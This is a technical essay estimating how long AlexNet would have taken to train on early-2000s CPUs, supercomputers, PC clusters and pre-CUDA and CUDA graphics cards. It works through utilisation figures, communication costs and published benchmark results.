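Convolutional layers account for 92% of AlexNet's arithmetic, but how to compute them with a matrix multiplication library is less obvious. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* (Chellapilla, Puri and Simard, 2006) showed how to do this for both the forward and backward passes, using a method called unrolling.

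A 3 by 3 filter fits in four positions on an image of 4 by 4 pixels and covers nine pixels in each. The nine pixels at each position become a column, and the four columns form a table with nine rows. The filter's nine weights form a single row, and multiplying that row by the table gives the filter's outputs at the four positions. If a layer has ten filters, their weights form ten rows, and one multiplication produces all 40 outputs. The table holds 36 numbers although the image has only 16 pixels, but Warden argues that the regular pattern of memory access more than makes up for the wasted space.

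In AlexNet's second layer, the filters on one of the two graphics cards form a table of 128 rows and 1,200 columns. The image patches form a table of 1,200 rows and 729 columns, with one column for each position. Multiplying the tables takes 2 × 128 × 1,200 × 729 operations, or 224 million. The other card's filters require the same number, which gives the 448 million operations counted for this layer. Arranging the numbers this way doesn't change the amount of arithmetic, but it lets a tuned library do the multiplication.

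Chellapilla and colleagues tested unrolling on networks for character recognition. On an ordinary processor, unrolled code using a matrix-multiplication library ran 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as their conventional code. This speedup is much smaller than Emmerald's 29-fold advantage over plain loops, probably because a convolution's few weights stay in the cache even in unoptimized code. If the same factor held for AlexNet, training it with conventional code on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 would have taken five to seven years instead of a little over two.

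Chellapilla and colleagues presented their approach as new in 2006, so a group in 2003 would have had to think of it independently. The idea is fairly simple, and anyone who already trained fully connected networks with a matrix library might have found it. But the few people who worked on convolutional networks were best placed to use it, and their networks were small enough to train without it.

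### How much of the peak rate AlexNet gets

The speed at which a library multiplies large square matrices is an upper limit on training speed, because training also includes rearranging each layer's input, pooling, normalisation, and multiplying matrices whose shapes the library handles more slowly. The best evidence of how much these steps slow training comes from *Caffe con Troll* (Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2015), which trained AlexNet on ordinary processors as well as on graphics cards.

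Hadjis and colleagues' graphics card took 2.75 seconds to process 256 images. An eight-core Intel processor with a peak rate of 0.7 TFLOP/s ran at 0.53 times the card's speed, so it took about 5.2 seconds. At 4.4 billion operations per image, that is 217 GFLOP/s, or 31% of the processor's peak. The card's utilisation was almost the same, and they conclude that training speed is proportional to the processor's arithmetic rate. The processor's utilisation could have been higher, at about 48%, because their list of layer sizes shows the layers fully connected across the two halves of the network, which would mean more arithmetic per image.

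The same processor did far worse with Caffe, then the most popular program for convolutional networks, reaching only 0.12 times the card's speed, a utilisation of about 7%. Hadjis and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the two programs to Caffe unrolling and multiplying the images one at a time, while their program combined many images into one large multiplication. With one image, the table was too thin to divide among the cores, and eight cores ran four times slower than one. With 256 images, the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of cores, up to four.

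This result reflects the difficulty of writing efficient software more than the limits of the hardware. Capable programmers, working years after AlexNet, left three-quarters of the available speed unused. Single-core chips would have lost less speed because programmers did not have to divide the work among cores. On the 1.5 GHz Pentium 4, Whaley's tables with 200 rows ran at nearly three-quarters of the speed of tables with 1,000.

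The other useful measurement is from a Pentium III. The training program of Aberdeen and colleagues ran at 163.3 GFLOP/s on 196 processors of 550 MHz, or 0.83 GFLOP/s each. That is 38% of the peak rate and 76% of Emmerald's best speed on the same chip. Their network had only fully connected layers and needed no unrolling, so the figure is somewhat too high for AlexNet. But the processors also lost time exchanging results, which a single computer would not have had to do.

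Three-quarters of the multiplication rate therefore seems a fair assumption for the older chips. At that rate, training would have taken about eleven years on the Pentium III, 2.2 years on the Pentium 4 and 16 months on the Opteron. The same assumption gives three and a half months for the four-core Core 2, but that is probably too optimistic because all four cores share one path to memory. Four to six months is a safer estimate, and corresponds to a utilisation of roughly 40% to 60%.

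A simpler rule is that a good program runs at half the processor's peak rate. By that rule, training would have taken seven years on the Pentium III, two and a half years on the Pentium 4, and four to five months on the Core 2. The last two figures agree well with the measurements. The seven-year figure is too low, because the Pentium III would have had to train the network faster than it multiplied matrices in most of the timings.

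From about 2003, a single PC could have completed the run within a few years, but a PC from 2000 could not. Someone who started in 2000 on a Pentium III would have finished several years after someone who waited and bought a Core 2. Using the half-width version of the network would have cut the time to 14 months on the Pentium 4 and to between two and three months on the Core 2. None of these machines would have allowed much research, since even the Core 2 could complete only two or three full runs a year, compared with about 60 on Krizhevsky's two graphics cards.

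A two-year run would also have been interrupted by power cuts and disk failures, but the program could have resumed from a saved copy of the weights and momentum. These take up 488 MB, so saving them would have taken about 20 seconds at 25 MB per second, a plausible speed for a disk of the early 2000s.

### Fitting the network into a PC's memory

The Pentium III and most Pentium 4s were 32-bit processors. A 32-bit program identifies each byte of memory by a 32-bit number, so it can refer to at most 4 GB, and Windows normally reserved half of that, leaving 2 GB for the program. A straightforward AlexNet program, at about 2.0 GB, would have been slightly too large. The more careful versions, at 0.9 GB or 650 MB, would have fitted easily. A 32-bit program could not have used all 5 GB of main memory in Krizhevsky's computer, but the training did not need that much. The 64-bit Opteron removed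 the 4 GB limit when used with a 64-bit operating system.

For most of the period, the constraint was how much memory people had bought. A Pentium 4 with 1 GB could hold the 650 MB version, and an owner with only 512 MB could add enough to fit it.

Training would have been hardest on PCs from 2000 because they had so little memory. The full network's weights alone would not fit in 128 MB and would fill a machine with 256 MB. A 512 MB machine could hold the narrower network of 13.8 million weights, which needs about 270 MB and is somewhat less accurate, but the full network would have to stay partly on disk.

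A program could have used the disk to make up for the shortage of memory, because the processor was so slow that the disk could nearly keep up. At 1.35 GFLOP/s, a 1 GHz Pentium III takes about 415 seconds to process a minibatch of 128 images. In that time the program has to move the fully connected weights and their momentum between disk and memory, about 1.2 GB in all. It can run the convolutional layers on a few images at a time and store their outputs on disk until the backward pass needs them, which adds another 1.2 GB. At 25 MB per second the transfers take about 95 seconds, so the run would take at most a quarter longer, and less if the disk worked while the processor was calculating. The program would have been unpleasant to write, and even with enough memory, the processor would have needed more than a decade to finish the run.

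### Were computers millions of times too slow?

AlexNet's two graphics cards together sustained about 1 TFLOP/s. By the estimates above, a 1 GHz Pentium III would have been about 700 times slower, a 3 GHz Pentium 4 about 150 times, a dual-core Opteron about 90 times and a four-core Core 2 20 to 35 times. Hinton's figure of "millions of times too slow" is too high for all four, by a factor of more than a thousand even for the Pentium III in 2000.

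Even inefficient software would not justify the figure. Plain loops ran 29 times slower than a tuned library on large tables. If a 1 GHz Pentium III ran the entire job that slowly, it would multiply at about 0.06 GFLOP/s, some 16,000 times slower than the two cards, and the run would take about 240 years.

A computer a million times slower than the two cards would do a million operations per second, roughly the speed of a scientific workstation in the late 1980s. Hinton's figure of a million is therefore about right for the years just after researchers published backpropagation. His smaller figure, thousands of times, fits the late 1990s, when he says researchers gave up on backpropagation. A 450 MHz Pentium III from 1999 would have been about 1,500 times slower than the cards if it used SSE instructions, and about 3,500 times slower if it didn't.

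## Could a cluster or a supercomputer have done it?

If the rate of arithmetic were all that mattered, the world's fastest computer could have trained AlexNet within a week at any time from 1997 on. TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest machines, ranks them by Linpack, a program that solves a very large set of linear equations. In June 1997 ASCI Red, an Intel machine at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, reached 1.068 TFLOP/s on Linpack. Dividing the operation count by that rate gives

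4.7 × 10^17 ÷ (1.068 × 10^12) ≈ 440,000 seconds, or 5.1 days

This is about as long as Krizhevsky's two graphics cards took fifteen years later. The table gives the same calculation for Japan's Earth Simulator, which led the list from 2002 to 2004, and for System X, which Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Apple desktop computers.

| Machine | Processors | Linpack rate (TFLOP/s) | One run at the Linpack rate | One run using 128 processors |
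|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red (1997) | 7,264 | 1.07 | 5.1 days | 290 days |
| Earth Simulator (2002) | 5,120 | 35.9 | 3.6 hours | 6 days |
| System X (2003) | 2,200 | 10.3 | 12.7 hours | 9 days |

The last column is included because AlexNet updated its weights after every 128 images. The simplest way to divide that work is to give each processor one image, which leaves all but 128 processors idle. The estimates assume that each processor keeps its share of the Linpack rate and that exchanging results takes no time. ASCI Red loses the most speed because its speed came from thousands of very slow processors. The Earth Simulator's processors were so fast that 128 of them, a fortieth of the machine, could have matched the two graphics cards.

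### Why Linpack flatters the machines

The usual complaint about Linpack hardly applies to AlexNet. insideHPC's *HPCG Benchmark offers a alternative way to rank Top Computers* (2018) quotes Mike Heroux of Sandia, who objects that Linpack does a great deal of arithmetic on dense tables of numbers, while many scientific programs now work on tables that are mostly zeros and do little arithmetic on each number. Like Linpack, training a convolutional network is mostly dense multiplication, so Linpack is a fair guide in this respect.

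Linpack overstates how fast these machines would have trained a network like AlexNet, because it is a single enormous problem. Solving n equations takes about two-thirds of n³ operations, and the Earth Simulator's TOP500 entry was for 1,075,200 equations. That is 8.3 × 10^17 operations, more than AlexNet's entire training required. The list also records the problem size at which a machine reaches half its best rate. For the Earth Simulator this was 266,240 equations, or 1.3 × 10^16 operations, more than 20,000 times the arithmetic in one minibatch of AlexNet. To train at the Linpack rate, the machine would have had to finish a minibatch every 16 milliseconds, including the time its 5,120 processors took to exchange results.

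The Linpack benchmark reached 88% of the Earth Simulator's peak rate, but real programs achieved less. JAMSTEC, the Japanese marine science agency that ran the machine, reported that projects averaged a little over 30% of peak and that a carefully optimised model of the atmosphere reached 65%. At 30%, the AlexNet training run would have taken about 11 hours, but only with minibatches large enough to occupy the whole machine.

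More recent supercomputers have the same difficulty. You, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ImageNet Training in Minutes*, calculated that the fastest computer of 2017 should be able to train ResNet-50, a later and more accurate image network, in five seconds. Their count covers only the forward pass, so 15 seconds would be closer. Their own run, with the same amount of training, took 20 minutes on 2,048 processors, so the processors ran at about 18% of their peak rate.

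In one respect, though, Linpack understates the machines' speed, because it uses 64-bit numbers and AlexNet needs only 32-bit ones. GCN (2004), a trade magazine for government technology staff, noted that System X's processors had a 32-bit vector unit that the benchmark left unused. That unit had twice the peak rate of the ordinary one, so System X might have beaten the times in the table if someone had written code for the vector unit.

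### Who could get time on them

The US Department of Energy funded ASCI Red through a programme focused on defence applications, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*. The Earth Simulator cost 60 billion yen, roughly half a billion dollars, and was built to model the climate and the solid earth. JAMSTEC accepted 40 of 73 proposals to use it in the first year and required projects to optimise their programs beyond a set level. A proposal to label photographs with a neural network would have been unusual for either machine.

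System X was much more accessible. It cost $5.2 million, when machines near the top of the list typically cost $25 million to $200 million, and more than 150 volunteers helped assemble it. *System X available for 'big science' research projects* (Nystrom, 2005) reports that Virginia Tech began offering time in January 2005 to researchers who would cover the cost. *System X advances computational science and engineering* (Virginia Tech, 2006) says that the university's own faculty and students, and their outside collaborators, paid nothing.

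By then the university had allocated 15 million processor-hours to a little over 50 projects, an average of nearly 300,000 each. At the Linpack rate, one AlexNet run would have taken 28,000 processor-hours. An average project's allocation would have covered about ten runs, or three or four if the program was only a third as efficient as Linpack. Materials science, fluid dynamics, biology and chemistry used 80% of the time, but the rules would not have excluded a computer vision student. A project at this university could therefore have trained AlexNet by about 2005, although the average allocation was too small for a year of trial and error.

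### Sixty-four PCs on an office network

Few research groups had a System X, but many could build a cluster of ordinary PCs. Suppose a group in 2003 bought 64 Pentium 4 machines running at 3 GHz and connected them with gigabit Ethernet, which carries a billion bits, or 125 MB, per second in each direction.

The obvious way to divide the training is data parallelism. Every machine holds a complete copy of the network and processes two of the 128 images in the minibatch. The machines then add up their gradients, and all of them make the same change to their weights, so the result is the same as on a single computer apart from rounding. At half its peak rate, each Pentium 4 does 6 GFLOP/s, which gives 384 GFLOP/s for the cluster:

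computing: 5.6 × 10^11 operations ÷ (3.84 × 10^11 per second) ≈ 1.5 seconds

The gradients for AlexNet's 61 million weights occupy 244 MB on every machine. Krizhevsky describes an efficient way to add them up. Each machine takes charge of one sixty-fourth of the weights, receives that part of the gradient from all the others, adds the parts together, and sends the total back to everyone. A machine sends about 240 MB while the parts are being collected and another 240 MB while the totals go out:

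pooling: 2 × 240 MB ÷ 125 MB per second ≈ 3.8 seconds

The network between the machines is therefore the bottleneck. A step takes 5.3 seconds, so 840,000 steps take 52 days. One Pentium 4 at the same efficiency would need about two and a half years, so 64 machines are only 17 times as fast as one. More machines would shorten the computing but not the pooling, which takes 37 of the 52 days.

A carelessly written program would have been far slower. In the simplest arrangement that You and colleagues describe, all the machines send their gradients to one master, which adds them up and sends back the new weights. The master would have to receive 244 MB from each of 63 machines and then send the same amount back to each, which takes about four minutes per step. The run would take six and a half years, longer than on a single Pentium 4.

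Real equipment also fell short of the rated speed. Warren, Fryer and Goda built a cluster of 294 Pentium 4 machines at Los Alamos in 2002 (*The Space Simulator*, 2003). The fastest rate they measured between two machines was 779 million bits per second, which would lengthen the pooling to about five seconds. The network card sat in an expansion slot that could carry only 133 MB per second in total, so a machine sending and receiving at once would have needed at least seven seconds. Boards with a wider slot avoided this limit.

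Their switch connected the machines in groups of 16 and could carry about 6 billion bits per second from one group to another. If every machine exchanged data directly with every other, sending data between groups would take about eight seconds per step. Passing the partial sums around a ring, from each machine to its neighbour, moves the same amount of data per machine but sends very little of it between groups.

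Each PC would also have had to read the fully connected weights from its own memory at every step to process just two images. At the 1.2 GB per second that Warren and colleagues measured, this would have added about half a second to each step. In total, training with plain data parallelism would have taken between two and three months.

Aberdeen and colleagues trained a neural network on a Pentium III cluster in 2000. At the speed they reached, the arithmetic in the AlexNet run would take 33 days. The title of their paper gives the price as 92 cents per million operations per second, which comes to about $150,000 for the whole cluster. But the gradients of their much smaller network took up only about 7 MB, and combining AlexNet's gradients across the cluster would have meant moving 35 times as much data.

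AlexNet's training is unusually hard to divide among machines in this way, because the machines must exchange a lot of data relative to the computation they do. Yang You and colleagues compare networks by dividing the number of operations per image by the number of weights, since computation grows with the operations and the data exchanged grows with the weights. The ratio is 24.6 for AlexNet and 308 for ResNet-50.

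### Sending less data, or sending it less often

Nearly all of the 244 MB comes from the fully connected layers, which do only 8% of the arithmetic. In *One weird trick*, Krizhevsky proposed that each machine keep running the convolutional layers on its own images but switch to model parallelism for the fully connected layers. In model parallelism, each machine holds part of the network and applies it to all the images. No machine needs the gradients for another machine's part, so the machines never send each other the fully connected gradients.

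On the Pentium 4 cluster, a step would go as follows:

1. Each machine runs its two images through the five convolutional layers and sends the 9,216 resulting numbers per image to all the others. Every machine receives 4.7 MB.
2. Each machine computes its sixty-fourth of the units in the first fully connected layer, for all 128 images. The machines exchange these outputs and do the same for the remaining two layers, which adds 4.2 MB.
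3. In the backward pass, similar amounts of data travel in the opposite direction, about 9 MB in all.
4. The machines pool the gradients of the 2.3 million convolutional weights, which takes 18 MB.

Each machine sends about 36 MB instead of 480 MB, and the communication takes 0.3 seconds. The whole run would take 17 days, or about 20 on machines with the narrow expansion slot. Each machine now applies its small share of the weights to all 128 images, so it no longer reads weights for only two. Memory is no longer short either, because a machine would need less than 100 MB for its part of the network.

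Krizhevsky tested the method on up to eight graphics cards, and eight trained the network 6.25 times as fast as one. He also cites a group that divided every layer in the same way and got a speedup of only 2.2 on four cards. The Pentium 4 cluster would have had an advantage over his machine in network capacity per operation, because his cards calculated more than 200 times as fast as a Pentium 4 but exchanged data only about 50 times as fast as gigabit Ethernet.

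Alternatively, the cluster can pool the gradients less often by using larger minibatches. With 1,024 images per minibatch, it computes for 11.6 seconds and then pools for 3.8. The run needs an eighth as many steps and takes 19 days. The program is the plain data-parallel one, and the only change is a larger step size. Krizhevsky got the best results by multiplying the step size by the same factor as the minibatch, although theory suggested the square root of that factor. Minibatches of this size reduced accuracy by about one percentage point, or half a point when he kept minibatches of 128 for only the fully connected layers.

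The methods of the time did not train AlexNet well with minibatches larger than about 1,024 images. Yang You and colleagues tried eight step sizes with minibatches of 4,096, and the network's first guess was right at most 53.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% with minibatches of 512. At the two largest step sizes, including the one given by Krizhevsky's rule, the network learned nothing and scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing among 1,000 categories.

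*Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) introduced the remedy, a method called LARS (layer-wise adaptive rate scaling), which gives each layer its own step size according to how large its weights are compared with their gradients. With LARS, AlexNet was as accurate when trained with minibatches of about 8,000 images as with minibatches of 512. Yang You and colleagues then reached 58.6% accuracy with minibatches of about 32,000, after replacing AlexNet's normalisation steps with a newer kind. They completed 100 epochs in 11 minutes on 1,024 Intel processors.

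| Method on 64 Pentium 4s | Images per minibatch | Computing + communication per step | One run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all weights | 128 | 1.5 + 3.8 seconds | 52 days |
| Pool convolutional weights, split the other layers | 128 | 1.5 + 0.3 seconds | 17 days |
| Pool all weights | 1,024 | 11.6 + 3.8 seconds | 19 days |
| Pool all weights, with LARS | 32,768 | 371 + 3.8 seconds | 14 days |

Krizhevsky published his method two years after AlexNet, and LARS came three years after that, so a group in 2003 could not have read about either. LARS would have helped the group little, because minibatches of 1,024 already remove most of the delay. The other two improvements are simple enough that a group might have found one of them after noticing that its cluster sat idle for most of every step. AlexNet already used a form of model parallelism, with half the filters on each card.

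The group could also have used the narrower, somewhat less accurate version of the network, which has 13.8 million weights. That would have cut the pooling time to 0.9 seconds and the run to about 23 days, with minibatches of 128 and no new method. Faster networking was another option. System X used InfiniBand, which carried about eight times as much data as gigabit Ethernet. On 64 of its 1,100 machines, a plain data-parallel program would have needed about half a second for pooling and finished in two weeks.

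### How the limits are modelled today

People planning large training runs now routinely use a more elaborate version of this calculation. The time for each exchange is the amount of data divided by the network's speed, plus a fixed delay, or latency, for every message. The latency on the Los Alamos cluster was 79 microseconds, which hardly matters when a step lasts seconds but adds serious delay when thousands of fast chips exchange small messages.

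Epoch AI's simulator applies this reasoning to large language models. The user enters a chip's speed and memory, and the speed and latency of the connections within and between groups of chips. The simulator then looks for the best mix of data parallelism and two forms of model parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications within a layer among several chips, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. The simulator outputs the highest utilisation the chips could reach for a training run of a given size.

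To demonstrate the tool, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculated the largest training run that the GTX 580, the card that trained AlexNet, could have supported in 2012 with an unlimited budget. They got 10^26 operations in three months, about 200 million times the AlexNet run and as large as the run they attribute to GPT-4. It would have taken 16 million cards at a cost of about $5 billion. The best arrangement used 1,024-way data parallelism, 32-way pipeline parallelism and 512-way tensor parallelism, the product of which is the number of cards.

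The simulation assumes ideal conditions, and several of its inputs are guesses, including the latencies and the 85% utilisation for a single card. It also differs from the Pentium 4 case because the network and the minibatch grow with the number of chips, and a larger network gives each chip more arithmetic to do for every number it sends. AlexNet stays the same size, so as more machines share it, each has less work to do and exchanging data eventually takes up most of the time. The result therefore does not show that AlexNet could have run efficiently on thousands of cards. It suggests that a group with thousands of processors in 2003 would have made better use of them by training a bigger network, or many networks at once, than by trying to train a single AlexNet in an hour.

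### What a cluster cost, and who already had one

Warren and colleagues paid $483,855 for their cluster in September 2002, or $1,646 per machine, and 44% of the total went on network cards and switches. Networking took such a large share because PC prices had fallen faster than switch prices. Researchers at the University of Kentucky, who also built clusters, noticed the same thing and worked on ways to reduce the cost of the network. At Warren's price per machine, 64 machines would have cost about $105,000 and 16 about $26,000. With the fully connected layers split among them, the 16 machines would have taken about two months per run.

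A group could have run such a cluster without much trouble. Los Alamos found the money for its machine in mid-July 2002 and was running Linpack on it by October. In the nine months after the initial repairs, 23 components failed in 294 machines, 16 of them disk drives. At that rate, a cluster of 64 would have had a failure about every two months, and a program that saved its weights daily would have lost at most a day's work each time.

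For $105,000, a group in 2003 could have completed about 20 runs a year. Krizhevsky's two cards, which cost around $300 each by Epoch AI's estimate, could complete 60. $105,000 is a lot for one student's project, but it is less than Aberdeen and colleagues spent on theirs. The whole Los Alamos cluster could have trained four networks at a time on 64 machines each. Allowing for its slightly slower processors and narrow slots, each run would have taken about 22 days, for a total of about 65 a year. Half a million dollars in 2002 would have bought as many runs a year as Krizhevsky had in 2012, but each would have taken three weeks rather than six days.

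Large web companies already had far more than this. Google tested MapReduce, its system for spreading a computation over many machines, on a cluster of 1,800 machines, each with two 2 GHz Xeon processors, 4 GB of memory and gigabit Ethernet, according to course slides from the University of Washington. At half their peak rate, the processors would have done about 14 TFLOP/s, more than System X achieved on Linpack. A single run across the whole cluster would have been slow, because the connections between its two halves carried about 100 billion bits per second, only a ninth of what 900 machines could send at once. Groups of 64 machines would have worked much better. Three such groups, about a tenth of the cluster, could have matched Krizhevsky's 60 runs a year.

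Google's later experience suggests that owning enough machines would not have been sufficient. In 2012 the company described Downpour, a training system scaled to 16,000 processor cores. Downpour avoided waiting by letting each machine send its gradients to a central store whenever they were ready, even if other machines had changed the weights in the meantime. Yang You and colleagues cite a finding that, on a fully connected network, 1,600 cores running Downpour did not do significantly better than a single graphics card. A company with thousands of machines in 2005 would have needed someone who wanted to train a large convolutional network and knew how to keep the machines from waiting for one another. Academic groups, including one that trained a neural language model on a cluster around 2002, had people with some of that knowledge but far fewer machines.

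## Could the graphics cards of 2004 to 2008 have done it?

A single Nvidia GeForce 8800 GTX, a gaming card released in late 2006, could have trained AlexNet in about seven weeks. The GTX 280, released in June 2008, would have taken about four. The 8800 GTX would have been roughly as fast as 64 Pentium 4s running the plain data-parallel program, which would have taken 52 days. Those machines cost $105,000, while the 8800 GTX cost about $400 by 2008.

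The graphics cards of 2004 and 2005 were in theory several times faster than the processors in the same computers, but they were so awkward to program that researchers got little benefit from them. They also had too little memory for a network of AlexNet's size.

### Arithmetic disguised as drawing

A graphics card draws a scene as many triangles and works out the colour of every pixel in them, dozens of times a second. The pixels can be coloured in any order, so chip designers built the cards to work on many at once. In a technical brief of May 2008, NVIDIA estimated that about 80% of the transistors on a graphics chip did calculations, compared with about 20% on an ordinary processor, where cache took up most of the area.

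In the early 2000s, graphics cards began to accept short programs called pixel shaders. The card ran the shader once for every pixel, and the shader's only effect was to set that pixel's colour. Game developers used shaders for reflections and surface textures. But a colour is four numbers, and the card can do the same arithmetic on the weights of a neural network.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (2005), explained how to train a network this way. Their program kept the network's numbers on the card as textures, the images that a game would paste onto surfaces. One step of the calculation went as follows:

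1. The program told the card to draw a triangle, but only the part inside a rectangle with the same dimensions as the table of results.
2. For each pixel in the rectangle, the shader read the numbers it needed from one or more textures.
3. The shader did the arithmetic and returned the answer as the pixel's colour, four numbers at a time.
4. The finished "picture" stayed in the card's memory, where the next step could read it as a texture.

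Subtracting one list of numbers from another fits this scheme well. Transposing a table is also easy, because the shader only has to swap the row and column when it looks up a number. Multiplying two tables is harder, because each entry of the product is a sum of many terms and a shader could not read the results of neighbouring pixels. The program therefore ran one shader to multiply the numbers and add the products in groups of four, then further shaders to add up the partial sums. Training a network with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the outputs) took about twenty different shaders, and the program called some of them several times for each example.

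Shader code was close to assembly language, in which the programmer spells out each instruction to the chip. Nvidia and its rival ATI also kept the design of their caches secret, so programmers couldn't arrange the work to suit the cache, the way matrix-multiplication libraries did for the Pentium 4. Steinkraus and colleagues could only guess at the cache design, and reported speeds well below what the two companies advertised.

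Sending data to the card was less of a problem. The connection carried 1 GB per second to the card and much less in the other direction, so the program kept the weights on the card and sent only the training examples. One of AlexNet's images takes up 0.6 MB as 32-bit numbers. Sending all 108 million images, counting repeats, would have taken about 18 hours.

### What the first experiments achieved

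Steinkraus and colleagues wanted to speed up handwriting recognition at Microsoft, where training took from one to more than three weeks, depending on the language. Their test network for recognizing handwritten digits had 784 inputs (one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image), up to 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs. With 1,000 hidden units, it had about 794,000 weights.

On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, the researchers' own program trained the largest network on 89 examples per second. Using Intel's tuned MKL library made training 2.2 times as fast on the same processor. A GeForce 6800 Ultra, one of Nvidia's best cards at the time, was 3.3 times as fast as the original program, but only 1.5 times as fast as the library. With 200 hidden units, the library was faster than the card.

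They put the work at about three multiply-adds per input for each hidden unit, which gives 3 × 784 × 1,000 = 2.35 million multiply-adds, or 4.7 million operations, per example. The sustained rates follow:

Pentium 4: 89 examples per second × 4.7 million ≈ 0.42 GFLOP/s

GeForce 6800 Ultra: 3.3 × 0.42 ≈ 1.4 GFLOP/s

At these rates AlexNet would have taken about 35 years on the processor and between ten and eleven on the card.

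Both figures are far below what the chips could do. The Pentium 4 had a peak rate of 12 GFLOP/s and could multiply large matrices at about 9 GFLOP/s, but this program ran at under 4% of the peak. The card ran at about 3% of its peak of roughly 50 GFLOP/s.

Much of the loss came from updating the weights after every example, which Steinkraus and colleagues preferred for handwriting. The 3.2 MB of weights did not fit in the processor's 512 KB cache. In the backward pass, the plain program also read them in an order that used the cache poorly, and the library was faster largely because it corrected this. The card probably lost most of its time starting dozens of small drawing jobs for each example. With minibatches and a good library, the same Pentium 4 could have trained AlexNet in a little over two years, so the 35-year figure is mainly due to the program.

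An ATI card, the Radeon X800, trained the largest network 7 times as fast as the plain program, but the trained network made about twice as many errors. The card calculated with 24-bit numbers, of which 16 bits held the significant digits. Training repeatedly adds very small changes to each weight, and with 16 bits a change smaller than about a hundred-thousandth of the weight is lost to rounding. The network therefore stops learning from small gradients, even when thousands of them point the same way. The 24-bit numbers were precise enough to run a trained network, and the ATI card gave the same answers as the processor. Nvidia's card used 32-bit numbers and trained as accurately as the processor.

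A year later, Chellapilla and colleagues moved a convolutional network to a graphics card. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* describes a pixel-shader version that ran 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as conventional processor code. Unrolling the convolutions and using a tuned library made the code on an ordinary processor 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast, so the card was only about a third faster than the optimized processor code.

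If the same held for AlexNet on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, adding a card of this kind would have shortened the run from 2.2 years to perhaps 20 months. Memory would also have been an obstacle. A 6800 Ultra usually came with 256 MB, and AlexNet's weights and momentum alone need 488 MB. A group could have run the convolutional layers on the card and left the fully connected layers, which account for only 8% of the arithmetic, to the processor, but that would have taken a lot of extra programming to save a few months.

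### The 8800 GTX and CUDA

The 8800 GTX made graphics cards much more useful for this kind of work. Earlier cards had separate units for moving the corners of triangles and for colouring pixels. The 8800 GTX had 128 identical processors that could do either job, as well as work unrelated to graphics. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a system for programming these processors in a version of C.

A CUDA program runs the same function in thousands of parallel threads. Each thread can read and write anywhere in the card's memory and keep a running total while looping over a row of numbers, so multiplying tables no longer requires a series of passes. Threads are grouped into blocks, and those in a block share 16 KB of fast on-chip memory. A programmer can copy part of a table there and reuse it many times, as libraries for ordinary processors do with the cache. CUDA also came with CUBLAS, a matrix-multiplication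 library, so a researcher who had expressed a network as table multiplications could run most of it on the card without writing any code for the card.

In *High Performance Pattern Recognition on GPU* (2008), Lahabar, Agrawal and Narayanan programmed the same network on an 8800 GTX twice, once in CUDA and once with shaders. It had 484 inputs, 128 hidden units and 10 outputs, and they trained it on 56,000 images of handwritten digits for 50 epochs. The CUDA version took 9.8 seconds and the shader version 20 seconds. FANN, a free neural network library, took 1,414 seconds on a 3 GHz Pentium 4.

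Based on the layer sizes, each example takes about 255,000 operations. The CUDA version therefore sustained about 73 GFLOP/s and the shader version about 36. At those rates, the AlexNet run would have taken 75 days with CUDA and five months with shaders. The shader version ran about 25 times as fast as the one on the 6800 Ultra, partly because the card was better and because Lahabar and colleagues processed thousands of examples at once. A programmer who knew shaders well could have trained AlexNet on an 8800 GTX without CUDA in less than half a year.

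The idea of using graphics hardware for this arithmetic was already several years old. Lahabar and colleagues trace it to a 2001 paper in which Larsen and McAllister multiplied matrices using a graphics card's functions for blending and pasting images.

### Why the reported speedups are too large

In Lahabar and colleagues' timings, the card was 145 times as fast as the processor, and other experiments from those years gave similar ratios. Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that a GTX 285 trained convolutional networks 95 to 115 times as fast as a processor. One of their largest networks took 34 milliseconds per example on the card and 3,752 on the processor. Results like these are probably one reason people believe that training such a network was hopeless before graphics cards.

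The ratios depend as much on the program running on the processor as on the card. If both programs use their chips equally well, the speedup equals the ratio of the two peak rates. For the 8800 GTX and the Pentium 4, that is 346 ÷ 12, or about 29. The rest of Lahabar and colleagues' factor of 145 is due to the inefficiency of FANN, the processor program, which used only about 4% of the Pentium 4's peak rate. The card would have been about 11 times as fast as a well-written program on the same processor.

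Scherer and Behnke compared their card with a single-threaded program that the compiler had optimised for speed. Their processor, a Core i7 940, had four cores, and each could work on four numbers at a time with vector instructions. If the program used no vector instructions, it left a possible factor of 16 unused, and dividing the card's 110-fold speedup by 16 gives about 7.

The clearest evidence comes from *Performance and Scalability of GPU-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (Strigl, Kofler and Podlipnig, 2010), which compares a GTX 275 graphics card with two CPU programs, a straightforward one and one that used Intel's libraries. With images of 104 by 104 pixels, the card was 23.7 times as fast as the straightforward program and 8.3 times as fast as the one using Intel's libraries. With the smallest images, 32 by 32 pixels, it was only 3.9 and 2.2 times as fast, because a small network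 does not give the card enough parallel work.

The table converts these results, and one by Raina and colleagues, to sustained rates estimated from the sizes of the networks.

| Card (year of the paper) | Processor program | Speedup | Card (GFLOP/s) | Processor (GFLOP/s) | Processor utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce 6800 Ultra (2005) | Plain code, Pentium 4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 0.42 | 4% |
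| 8800 GTX (2008) | FANN, Pentium 4 | 145 | 73 | 0.5 | 4% |
| GTX 280 (2009) | Tuned library, two cores | 73 | 261 | 3.6 | 7% |
| GTX 275 (2010) | Plain code, Core i7 | 24 | 28 | 1.2 | 1% |
| GTX 275 (2010) | Tuned libraries, Core i7 | 8.3 | 28 | 3.3 | 4% |

None of the processor programs reached 10% of its processor's peak rate, although Aberdeen and colleagues had reached 38% on a Pentium III cluster in 2000. Even Strigl and colleagues' tuned version ran at 4%, probably because it trained on one image at a time. Their graphics card reached no higher a share of its own peak, so the ratio of 8.3 may be a fair comparison of the two chips, even though both ran far below their peak rates.

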